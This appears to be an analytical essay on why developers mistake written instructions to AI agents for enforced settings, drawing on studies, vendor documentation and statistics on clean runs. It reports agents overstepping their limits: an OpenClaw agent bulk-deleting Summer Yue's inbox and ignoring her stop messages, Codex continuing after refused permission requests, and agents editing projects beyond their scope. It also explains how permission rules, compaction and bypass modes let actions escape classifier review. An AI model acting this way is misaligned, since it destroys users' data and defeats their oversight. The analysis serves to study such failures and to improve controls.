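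Worden explains the missing part in terms of common ground, the facts that two people in a conversation both hold and expect each other to hold. When the engineer says "understood", she and the manager both add the rule to their common ground, and either can refer to it the following week. Worden argues that language models have no stable common ground and produce phrases such as "I understand" because those phrases are frequent in their training data. His paper is a single-author draft, and its broader claim that models contain only patterns of words and no facts is open to dispute. His point about stability doesn't depend on that claim, because compaction can remove the rule from the agent's context while the developer still remembers it.

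*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) finds the same mismatch in research on politeness, morality and how speakers adapt to one another. Models reproduce the signals of cooperation without the social relationship that normally underlies them, yet users still judge polite systems more trustworthy. An agent's apology after breaking a rule poses the same problem.

The agent's reply has some effect because it adds text supporting the rule, but it can disappear from the context window along with the rule.

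### The case for governing agents like staff

Some researchers think the comparison with employees is a good basis for controlling agents. Bandara and colleagues make the fullest argument. They begin with research on why people comply with rules, including Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*. They take this research to show that people who follow rules only because of surveillance and punishment tend to stop when nobody is watching, while people who have internalised a rule follow it even in situations it does not mention. They propose that agents, like good employees, should think before they act. They compare the language model to the brain, the context window to working memory, and a request for human approval to asking a manager.

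Bandara and colleagues' method requires an agent to go through four steps before any action with consequences. The agent identifies the action, retrieves the relevant rules, reasons in writing about whether they permit the action, and then proceeds, revises the action or refers it to a human. The rules come in four layers, which apply to all agents, to one workflow, to one agent or to a temporary situation such as an emergency. They also recommend giving a reason with each rule, arguing that people comply better with rules they understand.

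The argument has strengths. Models can work with policies as organisations write them, in ordinary language, and many of these policies have no equivalent in a permissions file. A fixed check covers only the cases its author anticipated, whereas an agent that reasons about a rule's purpose might apply the rule to new cases. A manager can also inspect the agent's written reasoning afterwards.

Bandara and colleagues ran a small test of the method on a supply-chain system for supermarkets, repeating four scenarios ten times each with different wording. The agents made the correct decision in 38 of 40 runs and took an average of 0.65 seconds longer per action. In one scenario, an agent was about to submit a $45,000 order, although orders above $10,000 needed human approval. It referred the order to a human in nine of the ten runs. The researchers report that every referral was justified, but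 that does not account for the run in which the agent should have referred the order and did not. In both failures, the agent had retrieved the right rules and identified the conflict but reached the wrong conclusion.

According to the paper's abstract, building rules into an agent's reasoning produces more consistent and robust compliance than external enforcement. The experiment didn't test this, because none of its runs used external enforcement. The paper also doesn't report how often agents would have made the right decision with the same rules but without the four-step procedure. The evidence that agents can extend a rule to new cases is also weak. It comes from a scenario in which an agent avoided a supplier that wasn't on the approved list, but its rules already allowed it to contact only approved suppliers. Ordinary software could check a supplier against a list or an order against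 a $10,000 threshold.

A larger difficulty is that the comparison with good employees depends on internalisation, and Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that models do not internalise rules as people do. Their agents work through the rules afresh each time, and a separate program has to store the rules and insert them before every call to the model. This design may well be useful, since it deals with the problem of lost rules. But only that program retains the rules, so research on employees who have made a rule their own over several years cannot show how reliably a model will apply text it has just received. The researchers also note that the same question can produce different decisions on different runs, and that hostile text can lead an agent to treat a forbidden action as allowed. For applications that need certainty, they recommend adding a fixed check outside the model.

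## Why users expect an agent to execute instructions literally

A developer who relies on a written rule may think of the agent as a program rather than a member of staff. Developers have learned from decades of ordinary software that a program does exactly what they type. They may therefore expect the agent to obey "never touch production" simply because it has received the instruction, without any promise or sense of duty. They mistakenly believe that writing the sentence works like changing a setting.

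### How a written rule resembles a command

Programmers still do much of their work at a command line, where they type instructions. For example, the command `rm` deletes files on Linux and macOS. With the option `-i`, it prompts for confirmation before every deletion, however many files there are. If a user mistakenly types `--ask`, which isn't a valid option, `rm` prints an error message and deletes nothing.

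Claude Code can run in a terminal, so a developer can type `rm -i` in one terminal window and "ask me before you delete anything" in the next. The two instructions look alike, concern the same files and usually have the same visible result, a question before a deletion.

Instruction files add to the resemblance. A programming project usually contains several text files that programs read and apply. For example, `.gitignore` lists files that the version-control program Git should leave out of the shared repository. An agent's instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, can sit in the same folder, and the developer edits it with the same editor.

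Developers who build products on language models work with prompts that are even closer to code. According to *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), they typically store prompts in variables, functions or configuration settings, as fixed text with gaps that the program fills in when it runs. One prompt from an open-source project ends by requiring that the answer "MUST contain the url link only". The program only passes this line to a model as text, but the line looks like one of the program's own constraints.

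The comparison with programming has some basis. *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024), which draws on interviews with 20 developers, argues that some prompts are programs because they control features that many people use. It also concludes that writing these prompts differs enough from traditional software development to need its own tools.

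### Where the resemblance ends

A computer rejects code that breaks the fixed grammar of its programming language. Prompts have no such grammar, so "Never touch production" produces no error, however ambiguous it is. Fiannaca and Kulkarni (2023) wanted to give prompt writers the kind of editor that programmers use, and first had to develop other ways to find the structure in a prompt.

A model can also fail to follow an instruction without reporting an error, whereas `rm` reports a mistyped option at once. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared the behaviour of an agent built for personal reflection with the instructions in its system prompt. The agent mostly followed the rules that could be checked by counting. It kept 72% of its replies within a two-sentence limit and used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. The prompt also asked it to challenge users, but it did so only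 about 1% of the time, about as often as an earlier version whose prompt had not asked for this. The instruction had no measurable effect, but the agent kept working, and someone had to analyse the conversations to discover the failure.

Programs usually resolve conflicts between settings in a fixed order. Claude Code, for example, checks deny rules before allow rules. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that acknowledged an instruction not to install a tool but later acted on a more general instruction to be resourceful.

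The same text can also produce different results, because software picks each token according to probabilities. Zhang and colleagues repeated tasks three times under the same conditions. The gap between their success rates for single runs and for all three implies that at least 18% of the combinations of task and configuration succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A developer who tests a rule once, as they might test a command, therefore learns less from the result than they might think.

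### What beginners bring to prompting

Prompts lack the guarantees of code, and they also differ from ordinary conversation. An opinion article in Communications of the ACM argues that prompting confuses users because it resembles conversation but lacks the joint effort people put into making themselves understood.

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues studied this confusion in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), before agents were in common use. They gave people without AI expertise a prototype tool for designing a chatbot through prompts. Participants' expectations from instructing other people made their prompts less effective. They also tried ideas as they occurred to them rather than testing systematically, and generalised too readily from what they saw. Models have since become much better at following instructions, so the study is mainly useful as historical evidence that people already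 brought habits from human conversation to prompting when a prompt could produce only text.

Learning to program does not teach people to write good prompts, at least early on. Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, asked 120 beginners at three institutions to write prompts that would make a model produce working code. The students struggled even though the problems matched their level and software checked the results. *Substance Beats Style* reports that a prompt's success depended on how much information it contained, and that students got stuck making trivial edits. They may have made these edits because they treated the prompt as code, where correcting a single character can fix a broken line.

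Using chatbots does not give people an accurate picture of agents. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, for simple tasks such as planning a three-day holiday. Most participants often used tools like chatbots, but all were new to agents. They generally completed the tasks, but they had five main difficulties, one of which was that the agents' capabilities did not match the participants' mental models.

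### Instructions for a colleague and for an AI

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 software engineers, designers and researchers to hand over the same project to a human colleague and to an AI. They recruited the participants from their own institution, Google DeepMind. All the participants had extensive experience with AI tools that work for long periods, such as Claude Code.

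Each participant imagined managing a team with a new member and chose a complex project that would take a few months. They spent 20 minutes writing a specification, a document describing the work, for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI. The researchers varied which came first and told participants that the AI was competent, ran on the latest models and could execute code, search the internet and write documents. Afterwards, they interviewed participants about the differences between the two specifications.

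The specifications for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175 words for a colleague, although length varied widely from person to person. Participants gave colleagues a goal and let them decide how to reach it, often using questions such as "would you be interested in...". All 16 specified in detail what the AI should produce, and half also listed the sources it should use. The researchers compare the first approach to handing over a compass and the second to laying railway tracks.

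Interview participants described an AI that follows the wording of an instruction but not its intent, which the researchers call a "literal executor". One software engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain. He would expect a colleague to work out the unstated requirements and pick something simpler. Participants therefore broke their goals down into steps and added criteria for judging the results.

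Participants also worried that the AI would "steamroll" ahead, picking one interpretation of an ambiguous request and committing to it rather than stopping to ask. Many added check-ins and "tripwires", conditions under which the AI must pause. One researcher, who was delegating a literature review, felt that a list of instructions to an AI was somewhat final. She required it to get her approval at several points, including before it began searching for papers. A designer required a daily report on what the AI had discovered, where it was stuck and what it would do next. He also told it to explore freely between reports, a permission that participants did not think they needed to give a human.

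### Why more instructions do not solve the problem

The participants doubted the AI's ability to work out what they wanted, set priorities or monitor its own progress. They responded by writing more text, but that text helps only if the model follows it.

The researcher's requirement that the AI wait for approval is also only text, and Wang and colleagues' inbox agent sometimes broke a very similar instruction after compaction. A check-in also depends on the model recognising when to stop, and the agents that overreached in Zhang and colleagues' tests usually consulted the user too late or not at all.

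Users who think of an AI agent as a literal executor can easily miss that it may break a clearly worded rule. They assume that the agent won't supply anything its written instructions leave out and that it will carry out everything they contain. If both assumptions were true, every failure would come from a gap in the instructions, and writing longer instructions would be the right remedy.

Some participants' worries did not fit the idea of an AI that executes instructions literally. One feared that the AI would take "the easiest possible route" and declare the task finished too early, which an AI that carried out every written step could not do. Yet participants also responded to this worry with more detailed steps.

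Detailed instructions can still be worth writing. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, an agent told to "avoid long responses" averaged 3.8 sentences per turn, while a later version with a two-sentence limit averaged 2.3. A specific instruction to ask before a particular step may likewise work better than a request to use good judgement. But the later version still exceeded its limit in 28% of replies, and a similar failure to ask before changing the shop's production database might do harm, unlike an extra sentence.

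Petridis and colleagues never ran the specifications because they wanted to isolate the writing stage, so the study does not show whether the AI would have pressed ahead or whether the check-ins would have stopped it. The task was also only to write a document, so participants who would normally withhold a password or set a deny rule could not do so. The study therefore shows how people write when text is their only means of control, not whether they would choose text over an enforced limit. The participants were also few, technically skilled and, as employees of a large technology company, largely shielded from the cost of running AI.

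Petridis and colleagues remark that repeated use has "conditioned" people to issue direct commands. This is the closest these studies come to describing a learned habit of command, but the researchers attribute the habit to language models trained to follow instructions, not to older software. They cite earlier research to support the remark and did not test it themselves.

### How practitioners say they limit their agents

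For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about the agents they use at work. Twelve of them used Claude Code. The researchers then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely. Only 107 answered the questions about permissions, because the survey ended early for those who had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

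In the survey, 73.0% of the 115 respondents claimed to understand their agents' behaviour fully, and another 24.3% claimed to understand it partly. These are self-ratings, and Salerno and colleagues point out that people usually overestimate how well they understand something. The interviewees were less confident, and almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. One said they understood only the output and other "observable things". In the survey, 62.6% also doubted whether agents were really doing what the agents claimed, so at least three in ten respondents must have both claimed full understanding and expressed this doubt. They may have meant that they understood the results they could inspect, which is not the same as knowing whether a written rule will hold.

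Of the 107 respondents who answered the permission questions, 50.5% said they set guardrails in advance through "configuration or skills". Configuration can include a deny rule, whereas a skill is a packaged set of written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. A developer who blocked `git push` and one who wrote "do not push" in a skill could both have chosen this answer, so the survey cannot show how many respondents had an enforced limit.

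One interviewee was just as ambiguous, saying that the team limits its AI in advance, so that "there are directories you can't touch, or commands you can't play with". This sounds like a set of deny rules, but it could also describe a few lines in CLAUDE.md. Since the researchers based the survey's answer options on the interviews, practitioners may not distinguish between the two methods. The researchers may also have combined them only to keep the survey short.

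In the survey of practitioners, 56.1% asked for finer control over permissions or resources. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools so that they would not need constant attention. Someone who asks for this presumably does not think that a written instruction is enough to enforce a limit.

An interviewee, P12, described debugging with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission. After P12 refused several requests, Codex stopped asking but kept working. P12 concluded that it had ignored instructions and worked around the refusals.

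Salerno and colleagues caution that an agent that continues after a refusal has not necessarily bypassed it, because it may have found a permitted way to finish the task. Participant P12 could not tell whether the agent's new approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. The researchers distinguish blocking access to a password file from forbidding any action that needs the password, and recommend that products let users say which they mean.

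Other interviewees had seen agents do more than they asked. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed other projects as well. Another found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the README, the file that introduces the project. These agents may have stayed within their permissions, but they didn't behave like a program that does only what the user types.

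### What the studies did not ask

None of these studies measured whether people thought a written rule made a violation impossible, or how likely they thought a violation was. Petridis and colleagues' participants may have trusted their check-ins completely or added them as an easy precaution, and the documents would look the same in either case. The studies also did not compare people who had used command lines for years with people who had not. Users plausibly learn to expect literal execution from ordinary software, but this remains an inference.

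Researchers could directly test whether developers treat a written instruction as a setting by showing one group the sentence "never run `git push`" in an instructions file and another group a deny rule for the same command. Each group would estimate how many times in 1,000 runs the agent would succeed in running that command. Similar estimates would suggest that developers do treat the sentence as a setting. If the group shown the sentence expected the command to run much more often, its members would already know the difference, and they might still write sentences simply because sentences are easier to write.

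## How products present written instructions as settings

Products can also give users the idea that an instruction is a setting. Someone who has never opened a command line still finds an instructions field in a Settings menu, near an on/off switch. According to Norman, people form their mental model from things like controls, labels and manuals.

### What five products tell their users

ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, stores a user's lasting instructions in its settings. Programmers can write similar instructions for Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. DigitalOcean, a cloud-hosting company, lets customers write them for agents they build on its service.

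The table compares the wording of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, Cursor's *Rules*, DigitalOcean's *Agent Instructions*, and help pages from GitHub and Anthropic. The companies revise these pages without dating them, so the table uses their wording from autumn 2026.

| Product | Name and place of the text | Effect, in the vendor's words | After saving | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
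| OpenAI's ChatGPT | "Custom Instructions", a field under Settings, then Personalization | "applied immediately to all chats" | No confirmation described | No warning |
| Cursor | "Rules", under Customize in the sidebar or in project files | "Apply to every chat session" | Customize lists each rule and its status | AI guidance should not be the only security control |
| GitHub Copilot | "Personal instructions", a text box in the profile menu | "active until you change or remove them" | "Your instructions are now active" | Copilot may not always follow them in the same way |
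| Anthropic's Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, a text file | "context, not enforced configuration" | The command `/context` lists the files that loaded | No guarantee of strict compliance |
| DigitalOcean's agents | "Agent instructions" | A "plain language model setting" | No confirmation described | No warning |

Of the five, only Anthropic tells users outright that nothing enforces the text. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023), published when the feature launched, warned that ChatGPT might overlook instructions, "especially during the beta period". The current help article has no such warning. It also says in one place that changes reach existing conversations and in another that they affect only future ones, so a user who adds a rule halfway through a chat can't tell from the article whether the model has received it.

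A newer guide, OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026), calls custom instructions "settings" and suggests using them for "guardrails", such as a request that ChatGPT ask clarifying questions. It also says that instructions and memory will make ChatGPT behave more like "a reliable teammate". The guide therefore encourages both versions of the mistaken belief, that a rule is a settings change and that it is an order to a colleague. Anthropic also mixes the two. One part of Claude Code's settings file takes sentences about a company's systems, which Anthropic advises administrators to write as they would for a new engineer.

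In its documentation, GitHub warns that Copilot is "non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different results. But it also recommends organisation-wide instructions as "ideal for enforcing" preferences such as security guidelines. Copilot receives every set of instructions, with personal ones ranked first and the organisation's last, so a company's security guideline has lower priority than an employee's conflicting preferences.

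JetBrains, which makes programming editors, also puts the rules for its AI assistant in the Settings menu. In its 2026.1 help pages, the company says that the assistant "adheres to the provided guidelines", but then says that it will take rules of the "Always" type into consideration. Only the second description fits how a language model uses text.

### What "apply" and "enforce" mean

DigitalOcean's phrase is partly right. The instructions field is a setting, but its value is text, and the program's fixed procedure ends once it has inserted that text into the model's context. The user therefore controls what the model receives but only influences what the model does.

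Words such as "apply" and "active" blur the difference between a model receiving a rule and following it. According to Cursor's documentation, the "Always Apply" option includes a rule in the context of every chat session. The model therefore always receives the rule, but it may still break it.

The word "enforce" is more misleading. A company's administrator can write a rule for the whole team in Cursor and tick a box labelled "Enforce this rule". Cursor explains that this prevents team members from switching the rule off. Suppose the online shop's administrator writes "never change the live database" and ticks the box. Every developer's agent will receive the sentence, but the box doesn't stop an agent from changing the database. Cursor acknowledges that some teams use enforced rules for compliance, but warns them not to rely on these rules alone for security. Similarly, Anthropic doesn't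 let individual users exclude company-wide CLAUDE.md files, so that the instructions "always apply".

Troubleshooting advice can reinforce the confusion. The help-centre version of Cursor's *Rules* describes a rule as instructions that the agent "follows" and promises consistent behaviour "every time". If a rule doesn't seem to apply, the article suggests checking its type, description and file pattern, which all affect whether the model receives the rule. The article doesn't mention that a model may receive a rule and fail to follow it, so a user who trusts it will look for a wrong value, as they would with a faulty setting. Anthropic's advice covers both possibilities by telling users to check that the file loaded, then to make vague instructions more specific and look for contradictions.

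Some users have learned from experience that telling an agent a rule differs from configuring it. *Cursor Rules in Research Computing*, a guide from the Cooperative Computing Lab, a university research group, describes Cursor's rules as strong guidance and warns that "the model can still drift". But it also suggests that researchers use the rules file to list "any non-negotiables" for their code.

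### How Claude Code separates instructions from permissions

Claude Code's documentation makes the clearest distinction between instructions and permissions. Anthropic recommends that administrators use deny rules to block commands or file paths, and a sandbox setting for isolation. It recommends CLAUDE.md for code style, behavioural instructions and "data handling and compliance reminders".

For an action that must never happen, Anthropic suggests a hook, which is a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. The online shop could write one that blocks any command containing the production database's address. A hook can inspect the full text of a command, so it can also catch variants such as `git -C . push` that a simple deny rule misses.

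When settings files conflict, Claude Code follows an order of precedence, according to Anthropic's settings documentation, but it joins CLAUDE.md files together and gives the model the whole text. If one CLAUDE.md file permits database changes and another forbids them, Claude "may pick one arbitrarily". Anthropic recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because models follow longer files less reliably, whereas adding a line to a settings file does not make the other lines less reliable.

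Anthropic's permissions documentation says that instructions "don't change what Claude Code allows". DigitalOcean, by contrast, says customers can use the instructions field to set a friendly tone and to specify what content the agent is "allowed to share". A customer who wants the agent to keep salary data private could reasonably conclude that writing this in the field restricts the agent's access to the data.

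Anthropic's documentation is clear, but the names it uses can obscure the difference between instructions and settings. A Claude Code project can contain a folder called `.claude/rules/`, and Anthropic's example of one includes a file named `security.md`, described as "Security requirements". The model reads these rules as text. The neighbouring file `.claude/settings.json` can contain permission rules, which the harness applies. Both are called rules, so a developer who says "we have a rule against that" could mean either.

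The word "rule" also means different things in different products. Cursor's rules are text for a model, but OpenAI's *Rules* uses the word for command patterns in Codex, its programming agent. When Codex requests a command that matches a pattern, the program can allow it, ask the user or refuse. OpenAI reports using such rules itself to block dangerous commands or require approval for them. A developer who moves from Codex to Cursor will find another folder called `rules`, but a sentence there about the same command can't block it or make it require approval.

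Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, deals with the problem by listing each file with its function. It describes the main configuration file as "hard runtime controls" and AGENTS.md, Codex's equivalent of CLAUDE.md, as instructions in natural language. The guide also warns that real settings may not work as documented. Codex's documentation claimed that users could restrict which files it reads, but the Duke team found in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer, whatever users configured.

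### Why similar controls suggest similar effects

People learn what an unfamiliar control does partly by comparing it with the controls around it. In ChatGPT's personalisation menu, the instructions field comes with a switch labelled "Enable customization". Turning the switch off disables the instructions every time, and both controls keep their values until the user changes them. A user who has seen the switch work has some reason to expect a sentence typed into the field to work just as reliably. Nothing about the field's appearance suggests that the program guarantees only that the text will be delivered.

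Confirmation messages also make written instructions look like settings. If a user asks Claude Code to remember something, such as which package manager to use, the agent writes a note for later sessions and the interface displays a message such as "Saved 2 memories". A developer who typed "remember never to touch production" might see this message and assume that nothing more needs to be done. The note has been saved to disk, but the agent may not follow it. Most subagents won't even receive it, because Claude Code doesn't load these memories into them.

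A chat box causes a different problem because it gives every kind of sentence the same form. The shop's developer might type "The checkout page is slow. Find out why. Never touch production." The first sentence states a fact, the second makes a request and the third sets a limit that should outlast the task. In a traditional program, these would probably go in different places, such as a description field, a button and a permissions panel. In the chat box, the developer types all three in one paragraph and sends them together.

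Rules files also mix restrictions with conventions. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests a list of lines for customers to add to their agent's rules file. One line tells the agent not to create resources outside a chosen region unless asked, and another gives a pattern for naming resources.

This account of similar controls is based on how the interfaces look, not on experimental results. The vendors' documents contain no tests of how the labels affect users' expectations, and the video experiments by Chen, Kim and colleagues didn't vary the name of an instructions field. To isolate the effect of a label, researchers would have to give people the same field and the same sentence, change only the heading from "Rules" to something like "Notes for the model", and ask how often they expected the agent to break the rule. The product comparison shows only what vendors tell users, and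 many users may never read the help pages.

### When a second model checks the rule

Some products now use a second model to check an agent's actions before it takes them, which makes a stated rule harder to classify as an instruction or a setting. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user and can block them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. The current documentation lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

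The classifier reads the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md files and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the results of those calls from its input, so that hostile text on a web page can't influence the classifier directly. Anthropic lists many actions that the classifier blocks by default, including production deployments and mass deletion of cloud storage. The classifier normally allows the agent to push code to any branch of the repository it is working in, including the main one.

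If the shop's developer types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. The limit applies until the developer lifts it in a later message. If the developer wrote "wait until I review before deploying", the agent can't lift the limit by deciding for itself that the review has happened.

Users have to word permissions more carefully than prohibitions. "You can force-push" doesn't lift a block on force-pushing (overwriting the shared history of the code), because the user has to name the branch as well as the type of action. The approval normally covers a single action.

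However, Claude Code doesn't store "don't push" as a rule. The classifier looks for the sentence in the conversation at every check, and compaction can remove it. The developer has several other places to put the limit:

| Where the developer writes it | What reads it | After compaction | What Anthropic says about its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | The agent's model and the classifier | It may disappear | Use an ask or deny rule for a durable guarantee |
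| In the project's main CLAUDE.md file | The agent's model and the classifier | The harness loads it again from disk | No guarantee of strict compliance |
| As a sentence under `hard_deny` in the user's settings | The classifier | It remains in the settings | It blocks "unconditionally", whatever the user asks for |
| As a pattern under `permissions.deny` | The harness | It remains in the settings | It blocks before the classifier runs, and neither the classifier nor the user's intent can override it |

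The `hard_deny` list is the most confusing of these. It belongs to a settings file, and the command `claude auto-mode config` prints it among the rules in effect, but its entries are ordinary sentences. Anthropic calls the list's effect unconditional because neither exceptions nor user requests override it. The classifier still has to judge whether a command falls under one of these sentences, and it can be wrong. Anthropic also provides a command that uses a model to look for ambiguous entries, a check that an on/off switch wouldn't need.

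The classifier checks only the actions that remain after Claude Code applies the permission rules and then approves most edits to files in the working folder. A user could easily miss two consequences of this order. If the developer types "don't edit the payment code" and that code is in the working folder, most edits to it will never reach the classifier, so the limit depends on the agent's own model following it. If the developer previously added an allow rule for `git push`, the harness will usually approve a matching push without sending it to the classifier, even if the developer has typed "don't push".

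Anthropic has published evidence that the classifier catches many dangerous commands. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, a research vendor replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Participants refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The participants' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

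The result supports Anthropic's argument that automatic review can be safer than asking a tired user. It doesn't measure how well the classifier applies limits that users have stated, because the test used commands that were dangerous in themselves. "Don't push" forbids an action that would otherwise be harmless, so the classifier has to find the limit in the conversation to detect a violation. Auto mode let through about one in nine of even the obviously dangerous commands. Anthropic acknowledges that the mode "does not eliminate risk" and still advises users to review important changes to production themselves. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

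Codex has a similar but narrower feature. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works inside a sandbox and must request approval to go beyond it. A separate reviewer agent can answer these requests in place of the user. If the reviewer refuses, Codex tells the working agent to find a safer approach or ask the user. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. The reviewer only considers requests to leave the sandbox, so it doesn't stop the agent from breaking a user's rule inside it.

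Reviewers of this kind improve safety, but they make it harder to learn the difference between a sentence and a setting. A developer who types "don't push" and then sees Claude Code block a push could easily conclude that Claude Code enforces what users tell it. That would be correct for that push, but the same instruction could fail an hour later if compaction removes the sentence or if the developer switches to `bypassPermissions` mode, which turns off most checks, including the classifier. The sentence on the screen would look the same in either case, but in `bypassPermissions` mode it could only influence the agent's model.

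### The vendors' case for calling instructions settings

Vendors have reasonable grounds for the wording. Most people know what a settings menu is for, and an instructions field fits there as naturally as a language option. Few users would understand a field labelled "text to insert into the model's context". OpenAI introduced custom instructions in 2023 after users complained about having to start every conversation afresh. One of its examples was a teacher who no longer has to repeat that she teaches third-grade science. Cursor and GitHub also justify their features by saying that people shouldn't have to repeat themselves.

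The text also has an effect, as the experiments with and without stated rules showed. For most of the uses that vendors suggest, an occasional failure hardly matters. When GitHub (2025) announced personal instructions for Copilot, its examples included "Always respond in Portuguese" and "Use Vue 3 with the composition API" (Vue is a toolkit for building websites). If Copilot answers in English instead, the user notices at once and asks again, so calling such a preference a setting does little harm.

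The argument is weaker when the same field holds a limit that protects something valuable. GitHub suggests using the field for security guidelines, AWS suggests using it to restrict where an agent may create resources, and Anthropic's example for companies includes a rule against pushing to the main branch. If an agent breaks one of these rules, the user may not see it in the reply, and asking again may not undo it. Vendors could keep the familiar word for preferences and place a warning beside the field for users who type a prohibition there. Cursor already warns against relying on rules for security, but the warning is in its reference documentation and not in the help article that teaches people to write a rule.

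## Why runs without a violation strengthen the belief

Users also learn about an agent by working with it, and most of what they see suggests that it follows their rules. The developer at the online shop types "never touch production" and the agent works on the site for a month without doing so. The developer trusts the instruction a little more each week, although that month is much weaker evidence than it seems.

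### Why a clean run is weak evidence

If one copy of the shop's project has a deny rule that blocks `git push`, and another has the sentence "do not run `git push`" in CLAUDE.md, the two produce the same record of work unless the agent attempts a push.

Most jobs never give the agent a reason to break the rule. An agent that is changing the shop's colours has no need to open the production database, so it would stay away even without a rule. Even in tests that tempt agents, many runs without a rule are clean, meaning they contain no violation. In Qu's first comparison, a clean run was only about 1.2 times as likely with a statement of authorisation as without one, so one clean run is hardly any evidence that the statement had an effect.

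A run can also look clean because nobody noticed the violation. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post about Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, reports that agents overstepped more often when no obvious harm followed (20.8%) than when obvious harm did (17.9%). If the shop's agent reads a production table to check a column name, the site keeps working and the developer counts the run as clean.

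### The Summer Yue case

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues modelled an inbox deletion that happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Her job is to make AI systems behave as people intend. She ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini and sent it messages from her phone.

For weeks Yue had used the agent on what she called a "toy" inbox, which held unimportant email. The agent did well there and, she said, "gained" her trust (Landymore, *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*). She then gave it her real inbox. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on 23 February, she explained that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

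The agent started deleting emails in bulk. Willison describes a screenshot that includes a command labelled "Nuclear option", for everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, so Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes by hand.

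Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent also said it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory, requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. It ended with "It won't happen again."

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and attributed it to overconfidence after the weeks on the toy inbox. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) reported that her post had drawn nearly 10 million views by early March and that a speaker raised the case on the main stage of Mobile World Congress in Barcelona.

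Nearly everything publicly known about the case comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an article on an unofficial site about the agent, notes that there are no public session logs, no full transcript of the prompts and no investigation by the vendor. Some parts of the story are therefore better supported than others.

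| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Yue told the agent to wait for approval | Her post quotes the instruction | The rest of the agent's context |
| The agent continued after she told it to stop | Her screenshots, with times | Whether the messages reached the model while it was working |
| It removed hundreds of emails | The agent's own account | The exact number; some reports say the whole inbox |
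| Compaction dropped the instruction | Yue's explanation | No public log confirms it |
| Another instruction encouraged the agent to act | Another user's suggestion | Yue had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find, but thought she might have missed something |

Compaction is a plausible cause, because it also led to unapproved deletions when Wang and colleagues imitated the case. But their agent sometimes deleted emails even when the user had restated the rule after compaction, so a similar deletion can happen with the instruction still in context. The agent's claim to remember the instruction doesn't show that it was still in context, because Yue's question mentioned it and the model could have based its answer on the question alone.

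The stop messages may have failed for a separate reason. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* relays commenters' claim that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they are right, "stop" alone would have been a command to the program, while "Stop don't do anything" went to the model like any other message. Nobody has shown that "stop" alone would have worked in Yue's session.

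If Yue's explanation is correct, compaction caused the failure, and the toy inbox was too small to trigger it. In that case, she never tested the agent under compaction during her weeks of success, and another year on the same inbox would not have revealed the problem.

### What thirty clean runs can rule out

If an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* in each of *n* independent tests, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A common way to express what a clean record rules out is the 95% upper bound, the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

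(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 30 tests without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 9.5%. An agent that broke the rule in nearly one test in ten would still pass all 30 about one time in twenty.

That calculation assumes that every run gave the agent some reason to break the rule. If only 3 of the 30 runs did, then *n* is 3 for estimating how often the agent breaks the rule when it has a reason to, and the bound rises to about 63%.

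| Clean tests that tempted the agent | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

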